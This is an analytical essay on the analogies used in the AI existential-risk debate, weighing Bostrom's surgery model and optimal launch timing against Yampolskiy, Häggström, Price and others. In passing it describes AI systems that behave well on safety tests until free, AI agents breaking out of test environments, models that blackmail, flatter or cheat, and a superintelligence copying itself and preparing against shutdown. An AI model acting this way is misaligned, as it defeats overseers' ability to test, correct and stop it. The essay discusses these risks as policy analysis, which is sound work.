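Yampolskiy's more recent case for a permanent ban relies on the risk being taken repeatedly. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter how advanced AI becomes or who hacks it. If people take even a small fixed risk often enough, disaster becomes almost certain, but the total risk can stay low if the risk falls fast enough. If the first launch has a 1% risk and each later launch has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many launches there are. Yampolskiy needs to show that safety can't improve this fast, which he tries to do by claiming that control is impossible.

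### The patient who will die anyway

Hunt and Yampolskiy list Nick Bostrom among the thinkers whose concerns they share. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects their analogy. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill them at once, but if it succeeded, they would gain many years of better health.

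A one-in-six risk of death could be worth taking for an operation, but it would be insane to take in Russian roulette, which offers nothing worth dying for. Comparing AI to roulette therefore assumes, without argument, that the benefit of AI is close to zero. Bostrom thinks the benefit could be enormous, because superintelligence might cure every disease and reverse ageing. About 62 million people die each year. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

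His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. With a probability p that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

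This holds whenever p is below about 97%. The threshold comes from the same break-even formula, with 40 years to lose and an extra 1,360 to gain. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The model assumes a single launch, after which the danger is over, so Yampolskiy's point about repetition matters a great deal. If superintelligence brought a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, a successful launch would give people about 93 more years of life instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk for the launch itself would be 57%. At 2.5% a year, even a perfectly safe launch would shorten people's lives.

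### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's second model assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose that a share m of the population dies during a year's delay. They lose the chance of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about

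m × (1 − p)

Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay has to cut it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. The exact figure is slightly lower, because people also get to live through the year of waiting. Research that removes a tenth of the risk each year would take it from 20% to 18% in the first year, which is almost exactly enough, and the best delay is eight months.

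| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and Bostrom's own formula confirms the correction.)

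In the model, long delays are best when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary, and there is no reason to wait for research that achieves nothing. When progress is slow, launching immediately can be best even at high risk: if progress is 1% a year, it is best whenever the risk is below 69%.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly risk of death at every age, whereas most real deaths come late in life. His own figure for daily deaths implies about 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, a rate of about 0.76%. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk by at least about half a percentage point. If research removes a tenth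 of the risk each year, the best delay rises from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for today's population growing older and dying at a higher rate.

### Discounting and caution

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 40 remaining years shrink to the equivalent of 18, and the 1,400 years to about 33. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If it starts at 95%, the best delay is 93 years.

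If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today, the 33 years count as 65, the break-even risk rises to 72%, and the 29-year delay disappears. When the improvement is large enough, discounting even favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for a better life.

Few people would accept a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining years, so Bostrom also makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before. This lengthens the delays somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern. Even with this adjustment, under the paper's formula without discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 104 more years. Bostrom took the degree of caution from studies in health economics, and it is hard to know whether it applies to gambles this large.

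### A pause before the operation

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a finished system existed, because researchers could study the system and use it in their work. Yann LeCun made a similar point about jet engines. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts less than four months if the risk is 5% when the system is ready, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and just over six years if it is 80% or more.

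These pauses don't make the launch safe by ordinary standards. After a 1.3-year pause, a 20% risk would still be about 10%, the same as the crash risk in Harari and colleagues' plane analogy.

If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to build it quickly and then pause before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a system that would normally take five years to build, the best plan is to build it immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 10.5%. Taking the full five years and then pausing would lower the risk only to 9.4%, and many people would die in the meantime.

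The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that a finished system is harmless until somebody launches it, which was doubtful even before AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Bostrom himself says there may be no single moment of launch. If a company uses the system for its own research during the pause, some of the danger has already begun.

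He also adds safety tests to the model, so that developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average delay to three years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. But a system that recognised a test might behave well until it was free. Hunt and Yampolskiy cite this danger, called the "treacherous turn", and credit Bostrom himself with warning of it.

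Someone also has to be able to pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading company pause by using up its lead over rivals, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. He worries that a government moratorium could push AI into military projects, and that a global one could become permanent. He still thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance.

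### People who might exist later

All these results rest on a person-affecting view, on which a choice should be judged only by its effects on people who exist now. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse.

The surgery analogy depends on this view. Heart disease will kill the patient, and old age will kill everyone now alive, but humanity as a whole doesn't have a fatal illness, because children carry on after their parents die. An operation that risks extinction therefore looks reasonable if the patient is each living person, but much less reasonable if the patient is humanity.

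A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much this matters. The reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. No entry in Bostrom's table called for an immediate launch any more, and all the delays were at least four years. (If safety research is making no progress at all, the sacrifice achieves nothing.)

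Under a stricter test, only humanity's survival matters. The risk of waiting is then that something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, causes extinction first. The table compares the results, assuming that a successful launch would end all such dangers.

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans of people alive now, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
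| Lifespans of people alive now, with the real death rate | About 10 years | 7% |
| The first row, but giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival only, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival only, with a 0.1% yearly chance | 29 years | 0.9% |

Every row starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk, and he doesn't retract that. He calls the person-affecting view one part of a more complicated ethics and leaves an analysis that includes future generations to later work.

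Some readers thought that no sensible government would take this view. One imagined everyone on Earth becoming infertile but living happily until death. Most politicians would surely call this a catastrophe, but a person who cares only about the welfare of living people would have no objection. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, so their behaviour is closer to the person-affecting view than to neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. He is right about the spending, but many positions lie between these two. People who would sacrifice only a tenth of their life expectancy are much nearer to the person-affecting view, and their willingness to sacrifice that much was enough to change the advice.

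### Nobody asked the patient

A surgeon needs the patient's consent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent and calls the omission "shockingly elitist". He had argued in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that a decision like this requires informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse, so he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

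Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from another reader that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the pros and cons can still help them choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But doctors may operate without asking only when a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and humanity is able to decide.

Asking might well change the answer, even if everyone voted selfishly. Suppose that the risk from AI is 20% and would fall to 18% after a year's wait. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year, waiting would reduce the chance of a long life by about eight percentage points and add back only two, so they should want to launch now. A healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying would lose less than a tenth of a point and gain the same two, so they should wait. Waiting is better for anyone whose yearly risk of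 death is below about 2.5%, a level people in rich countries reach in their early seventies. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so a selfish majority would vote to wait.

The vote would go against the people with the most to lose from delay. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore be faster. Häggström's majority rule doesn't give these people informed consent in the medical sense. A hospital can't refuse to treat one patient because most of the others would prefer to wait. Superintelligence, however, would be a single operation on everyone, so any decision will override somebody. A vote would at least give the dying a say, which they don't have when a company decides.

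Häggström also doubts that most people would accept the gamble. He guesses that if somebody offered them life to the age of 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would find the offer absurd. He has no survey to support this, and seriously ill people accept risks well above 1% for surgery. But he is surely right that someone should find out whether people would accept the gamble before taking it on their behalf.

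### What the patient wants

Other critics object that the model counts years and quality of life but leaves out what people want. People may want their children to grow up, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that AI could help people understand the world better, and that most people already use technology they can't explain. He also argues that concern for children favours delay while concern for parents favours haste, so the two might roughly cancel out.

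They may not cancel out in a particular family. Suppose the 85-year-old cares about a grandchild as much as about herself, and the grandchild's yearly risk of death is 0.1%. Their average risk of dying during a one-year wait is about 4%, which is more than the two percentage points they gain by waiting, so both should want to launch. If she has four grandchildren, the average risk for the five of them is only about 1.7%, and they should wait.

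The wish for the world to continue is harder to fit into the model, because people who exist now can have it. A woman without children may care deeply that humanity survives her. Bostrom excludes this wish when he sets aside future generations, but the person-affecting view doesn't require him to. He could count existing people's wishes, including those about the future, and still give no weight to people who will never exist.

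### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. One reader argued that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is worth taking for 1,400-year lives, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest those long lives, because both produce the same average length of life. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though it would leave about 250 million survivors who could rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody.

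Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy stops increasing, and that he never meant that such a risk was acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. He also said that some people care about equality of outcomes, and the second plan leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing.

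The first reply is correct, but the problem remains at lower risks. With a 10% risk at launch, the corresponding plan is to kill 820 million people so that the others can live for centuries, and most people would reject that too. The second reply relies on the difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them, which also separates building a dangerous AI from ignoring an asteroid. But it counts against Bostrom's own models, which treat the deaths a company would cause in a failed launch as no worse than deaths from old age during a delay.

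### Other treatments and worse outcomes

Bostrom states in the paper's title and introduction that he considers only existing people, but he writes without qualification that the "appropriate analogy" is surgery and not Russian roulette. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom recommend haste and then disown the recommendation when someone objects. Bostrom does write that the paper "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Readers who remember only the surgery analogy may miss this disclaimer, and they will also miss several assumptions that the analogy makes easy to accept.

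The surgery analogy treats superintelligence as the only cure for ageing, whereas a heart patient usually knows what other treatments exist. Readers proposed slower medical research, narrower AI tools and preserving the brains of the dead for later revival as alternatives. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to less risk of death than ten years do now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could affect the result more than many of the factors he models in detail.

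Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million barely changes when to launch, though one reader also called the 1,400 years arbitrary and thought a million would justify an immediate launch in nearly every case. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching is optimal in the model once the risk is below 18.6%. With a lifespan of a million years, that threshold rises only to 19.2%, because even a very large benefit is worth a short wait for better odds. Lowering the lifespan to 60 years has a larger effect, reducing the threshold to about 6%.

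The break-even risk also depends on how many people get the treatment. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 25%.

Finally, the worst result of surgery in Bostrom's analogy is death, but several readers feared something worse, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would be just under 49%. People who think such outcomes are likely should be much less willing to launch, even if they care only about themselves.

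### Facts and values

Yampolskiy and Bostrom disagree mainly about facts. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control superintelligence, the risk is close to 100% and safety research can't reduce it. Under Bostrom's model, the best choice is then never to launch, which is the ban Yampolskiy wants. If Bostrom is right that safety can improve quickly, Yampolskiy's main argument for a permanent ban fails. They also disagree about whether the danger would return with every new system. Other factual questions are whether superintelligence would defeat ageing, whether ordinary medicine could do it first, and whether a pause would hold.

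Häggström's main objections concern values. He could accept every number in Bostrom's tables and still deny that it is acceptable for a few people to take the risk for everyone, or that future generations count for nothing, and no experiment could prove him wrong. A good survey could reveal people's actual preferences, but how much those preferences should count is again a question of values. Discounting also involves both facts and values, because researchers can measure how impatient people are but not how impatient a government ought to be.

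How much the values matter in practice depends on facts such as how quickly research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. At the real death rate, someone who cares only about living people should wait about ten years and someone who cares only about humanity's survival might wait 29, so neither should launch now. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first person should launch immediately and the second might wait 79 years. Russell could object in either case if a company chose the date by itself.

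## Which objections answer the argument

A difference between AI and a plane, an asteroid or a heart operation answers the argument only if the argument relies on the feature that differs. Critics often dismiss these comparisons by saying that AI is different, and some of them point to a difference that has no bearing on the argument. Others deny a similarity that the argument needs, usually by saying that holding back has serious downsides or that people can control what happens. Still others accept the reasoning but reject a premise, most often the claimed probability of disaster.

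### Dragons don't exist

In an appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer people who think AI will be manageable if it improves slowly. They imagine someone trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. How fast the dragons grow up makes little difference, because once mature they "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this analogy clearly flawed in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that because "dragons don't actually exist", nobody can know whether slow growth would make them safer. But Yudkowsky and Soares's story is a counterexample to the general rule that people can always handle a danger that grows slowly, so the dragons needn't be real. Slow growth doesn't help the owner if nothing he does in the meantime changes what the dragons want.

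Barnett and colleagues then make a much better objection. They say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. If so, AI developers can use the time that the dragons' owner wastes, and the story no longer resembles AI in the way that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares need to answer this objection, and they try to by arguing that a fix that works on a weak system may fail once the system is strong enough to resist.

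Barnett and colleagues also deny that AI is alien. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, flattery and cheating by AI models as evidence of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all distinctly human vices. This objection is relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts alien motives, but not to Stuart Russell's story about the email from Sirius, which doesn't depend on how the newcomers think. One reader of the essay thought alienness was irrelevant even to the book's argument, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too.

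### Who chooses the comparison

In a 2024 essay, *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett complained that people choose analogies selectively, for the image they evoke, and that these analogies give listeners a false picture of how AI works. He was mainly concerned with analogies used to explain or predict what AI will be like. Analogies that advise how to act have a different purpose, so his complaints need to be tested separately for them.

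Choosing an analogy selectively does no harm when someone only wants a counterexample, because finding one requires being selective and one is enough. It is a serious problem when someone wants to apply the verdict about the analogy to AI. With the same one-in-six risk of death, a speaker who dislikes AI can choose Russian roulette and one who likes it can choose heart surgery, and the two will reach opposite conclusions.

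Barnett and colleagues also choose their analogies selectively. To show that hidden malice is an implausible explanation for friendly behaviour, they mention a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office and might, in theory, be planning to poison everyone. People trust the cookies because coworkers have shared food countless times and almost never poisoned anyone, but there is no such record for superintelligence. They also dismiss the dragons as imaginary shortly after relying on an imaginary case of their own, in which people genetically engineer their descendants to be smarter over many generations and correct problems along the way.

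The complaint that analogies give a false picture of AI also applies to analogies used to give advice. Someone who hears about the aliens' email may be persuaded to prepare, but may also come away thinking that AI will arrive from outside, fully formed, on a date nobody can influence. Comparing AI to an asteroid suggests that nobody gains from the danger. Speakers can avoid this problem by choosing more ordinary examples. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about a public debate on AI risk, points out that people routinely look thirty years ahead when they save for retirement or plan cities. Saving for retirement refutes "it is decades off, so it can wait" as well as the alien analogy does, without suggesting anything false about what AI is like.

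Barnett and colleagues complain more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables in place of evidence. Another reader replied that arguments about machines that don't exist yet have to be partly logical, and that it is silly to answer them only by saying there is no empirical evidence. That reply is right about an argument that refutes a general rule, but wrong about a claim such as "AI trained by current methods will have alien motives", which a parable can illustrate but can't support.

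### Who can turn it off

In 2016 a reporter asked Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, about AI causing human extinction. Schmidt replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similar advice, "don't build one", for anyone who fears a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer".

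Both remarks are relevant to the asteroid analogy, because nobody can switch off an asteroid or decide not to build it. Pinker's "Don't build one" is the same advice as the plane analogy's "don't board", so it is not an objection to that analogy, and Harari and colleagues could quote it in support of their own argument.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes both men and presents their reasoning as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". According to this argument, before superintelligence can threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to shut it down, and they could stop at any of these points.

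Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, copy itself to other computers and prepare for any attempt to turn it off. This follows fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including planning and persuasion, but it won't persuade a critic who doubts that anyone will build such a thing. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but worry that developers won't recognise a dangerous system in advance or won't agree to stop. Their evidence is that no AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 weakens that evidence a little, though one company stopping briefly is much less than the 2023 proposal called for.

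Yann LeCun made the same kind of objection on Twitter in 2023. According to *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he wrote that the worst outcome was that people would fail to make AI systems safe "and we won't deploy them". A commenter there distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. Anyone who makes the second claim has good reason to support tests that would reveal the threat and institutions that could order a halt.

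*Munk AI debate* uses fire to explain the difference. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, because fire departments and building codes prevent it. An outside observer can reasonably conclude that such fires aren't much of a problem, but the fire chief can't. LeCun was running AI research at one of the companies he expected to solve the problem, so his position was more like the fire chief's than the observer's.

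He also argued that caution can mean giving up large benefits. In the TIME interview, he said that the printing press had let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but that the benefits were so overwhelming that "you might want to live with those risks". This is a good objection to the plane analogy, because the passenger in it gives up very little by staying at home.

Some critics object that the real danger is human carelessness or malice, with AI as the tool. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Argument from Human Frailty". Its conclusion is that people needn't spend much on studying superintelligence, because they already have reasons to prevent recklessness and misuse. This objection doesn't weaken the insurance analogy, because a homeowner needs protection from fire whether the cause is bad wiring or a guest who smokes in bed. The cause does affect which precautions are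 worth taking, but Swoboda and colleagues sensibly reply that working out which human failings matter most may itself require studying the disaster scenarios.

### Rejecting the probability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She could accept every step of the argument about the plane and still keep working on AI, because she thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low. LeCun made this distinction explicitly when he told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", and added, "But that's a big jump to make."

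Supporters who respond to Mitchell by describing the plane more vividly are wasting their time. They need evidence about AI.

The table shows which objections matter for each use of the main cases. Nearly every entry in the last column could also include doubts about the probability of disaster.

| Case | General claim it refutes | Objection to the counterexample use | Objection to the verdict-transfer use |
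|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens' message | A danger decades away can wait | "I am waiting because nobody knows what would help" | Early work on AI may achieve little |
| Overpopulation on Mars | Every conceivable danger deserves work now | Nobody claims that | Companies are already building AI |
| Alien starship | If nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine | "I was relying on the record of past inventions" | Astronomers can see the ship |
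| Plane | A disaster that probably won't happen is an acceptable risk | "I accept only risks that bring large benefits" | AI offers more than a trip does, and refusing may not protect anyone |
| Asteroid | People can ignore a danger until most experts expect it | "I doubt the experts' methods, however many of them agree" | People build AI, gain from it and could stop |
| House insurance | Only people who expect a disaster should pay to avoid it | "I would pay, but not that much" | Nobody knows how much safety the money buys |
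| Russian roulette | People may impose any risk that they also run themselves | "The public has agreed to this one" | The game offers no benefit worth dying for |
| Heart surgery | A high risk of death is never worth taking | "It is never worth imposing on someone else" | Humanity has no fatal illness, and there may be other treatments |

The critics hardly mention AI in the third column's objections, because each of them either gives up the general claim or narrows it.

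### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends a principle that several of these cases share. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks educated people overlook this principle because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

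He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the evidence required depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency room doctors try hard not to send home anyone having a heart attack, so they keep many patients who turn out to be fine. Criminal courts try hard not to convict the innocent, so they let some guilty people go.

Nobody has learned from experience which checks to make for new dangers. Price suggests listening to experts as far as one can identify them, expecting them to say unwelcome things, and remembering that others may have their own reasons to discredit them. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the booster rockets after a freezing night.

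Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol at first recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

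Price adds that, according to the investigation, NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

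Like Cowen's record of past inventions, the shuttle's 24 earlier successes were weak evidence of safety. Even with a 1 in 100 risk of failure on each launch, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. But the 1 in 100 was an estimate for launches in general, and Boisjoly was warning about a launch on one cold morning.

Price admits that AI differs from the shuttle in several ways. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, whereas many leading scientists fear a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. NASA and Thiokol also had procedures for hearing the engineers' advice, though they used them badly. AI had no comparable institutions in 2023, so Price concludes that others, such as scientific journals, have to bear more of the responsibility in the meantime. The biggest difference is the number of lives at stake, seven for the shuttle and eight billion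 for AI. This difference strengthens his argument, because a worse disaster should get attention at a lower probability.

### Serious enough for what?

Someone can accept Price's principle and still deny that it determines what to do about AI. For example, suppose a catastrophe would lose 1,000 units of value and success would gain 50, so the project breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is about 4.8%. A safety study that uses 0.1 units and removes a tenth of the risk is worth doing once the risk passes about 0.1%. Anyone who puts the risk between those two figures should do the study and go ahead with the project.

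If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both thresholds would fall to about a tenth of their previous level. Price is therefore right that a worse catastrophe lowers the threshold for responding, but each response has its own threshold, and the one for attention is far lower than the one for stopping. Similarly, the emergency room in his example will keep a patient overnight on slight evidence of a heart attack, but no surgeon will open the patient's chest until the evidence is much better.

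Price blurs the two when he proposes the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. That rate shows how safe airlines have made flying, not the highest risk worth taking for a large benefit. Price's argument about attention doesn't need the number and would be better without it.

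Some critics make the opposite mistake. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replies that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That is a fair challenge to someone who puts the risk at 50%, but a signer who puts it at 1% could consistently want a great deal of safety research and no shutdown. *Munk AI debate* takes a similar position. It puts the chance of extinction within 50 years above 10% but weakly opposes a ban on large training runs, and compares this to thinking that alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back.

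The evidence someone needs before acting should therefore depend on the action. Price says that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to eight billion deaths. This argument is convincing when the proposal is to test models or pay for research. But if Nick Bostrom is right about the lives superintelligence might save, a permanent ban could also be a terrible mistake, so its supporters bear a burden of proof too.

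### Talking about the asteroid

Price wrote his paper to criticise the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. He had first criticised it in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). The editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". Price calls this close to reckless, because Nature's editors lacked the expertise to be sure that Russell and other leading scientists were wrong, and with stakes this high they needed to be very sure.

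He is right about that contrast, which takes for granted that the existential risk isn't real. But most of the editorial's case is about the effects of talking about doomsday. Nature argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still agree with all of this. Price's principle doesn't answer these points, because we can't infer from the size of a danger whether talking about it helps.

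Max Tegmark's asteroid analogy fails to answer the argument for the same reason. Tegmark replied to complaints about distraction that nobody would keep quiet about a real asteroid. But Nature claimed that talk about powerful AI makes people build it faster. If that is true, AI differs from an asteroid in the respect that matters to Tegmark's reply, because discussing an asteroid doesn't speed it up. He needed to show that the claim was false or that the warnings do more good than harm.

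Swoboda and colleagues do examine the claim. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They agree that investment in AI rose sharply, with generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also don't find that politicians forgot about present harms. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in the same month he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

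This is reasonable evidence about distraction. It is weaker on whether the warnings encouraged a race, because Swoboda and colleagues leave out the best example. People worried about AI risk helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies may have made AI safer, but they didn't slow it down.

### Premises or inferences?

Swoboda and colleagues rewrite each sceptical argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and find the faults in the premises. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) reach a similar result for both sides of the AI debate in a much larger study, *Why They Disagree*. They analysed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known people from each side. Two language models independently broke the guests' arguments into premises, and a third compared and combined the results.

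The models found 82 arguments about extinction, of which 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. Pairing every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each pair, the models looked for the earliest point of conflict. For LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, that point was whether people can control advanced AI through its design.

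| Type of premise | Share of the earliest conflicts | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 27% | 15% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional (what a term means) | 17% | 4% |
| Moral (what is good or bad) | 1% | 15% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides hardly disagree about values. In their view, the optimists mostly think of AI as something people design, and the pessimists think of it as something that emerges from training in ways nobody can fully foresee.

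The 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 arguments, so the figures are less reliable than they may appear. Each optimistic argument appears in up to 43 pairs, so one guest with an unusual premise can affect dozens of results. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. The models classified the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, though it concerns machines that don't exist yet and could easily count as a forecast. However, two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them.

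A deeper problem with using the study to decide between premises and inferences is that its method assumes each speaker is coherent, so it can't show that people reason badly. The models fill any gap in an argument with an unstated premise, and about 96% of the arguments needed at least one. If a guest said that nobody knows what AI will do, so it will be fine, a logician might call this a bad inference. The models would instead add the premise "things nobody understands usually turn out fine" and record a disagreement about that.

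The low figure for morality needs similar care. More than 90% of the moral premises were unstated, so the models had to supply them. The published examples include "humanity being destroyed is bad", which nobody in the debate denies. Olle Häggström's objection that a few people have no right to take the risk for everyone would be hard to detect if the guests never discussed it.

Whether a premise is a general rule or a claim about AI matters more for judging analogies. An invented case can refute "distant dangers can wait" or "things nobody understands usually turn out fine", because these rules cover every kind of danger, but it can't refute a claim about AI such as "developers can control AI through its design". If Truong and colleagues are even roughly right, most of the dispute is over claims about AI, and the analogies with aliens, planes and asteroids can settle only a small part of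 it.

### Do the analogies change minds?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether the plane, the asteroid or any of the other analogies changes people's views about AI. The closest evidence is in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a new estimate. In the main poll, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

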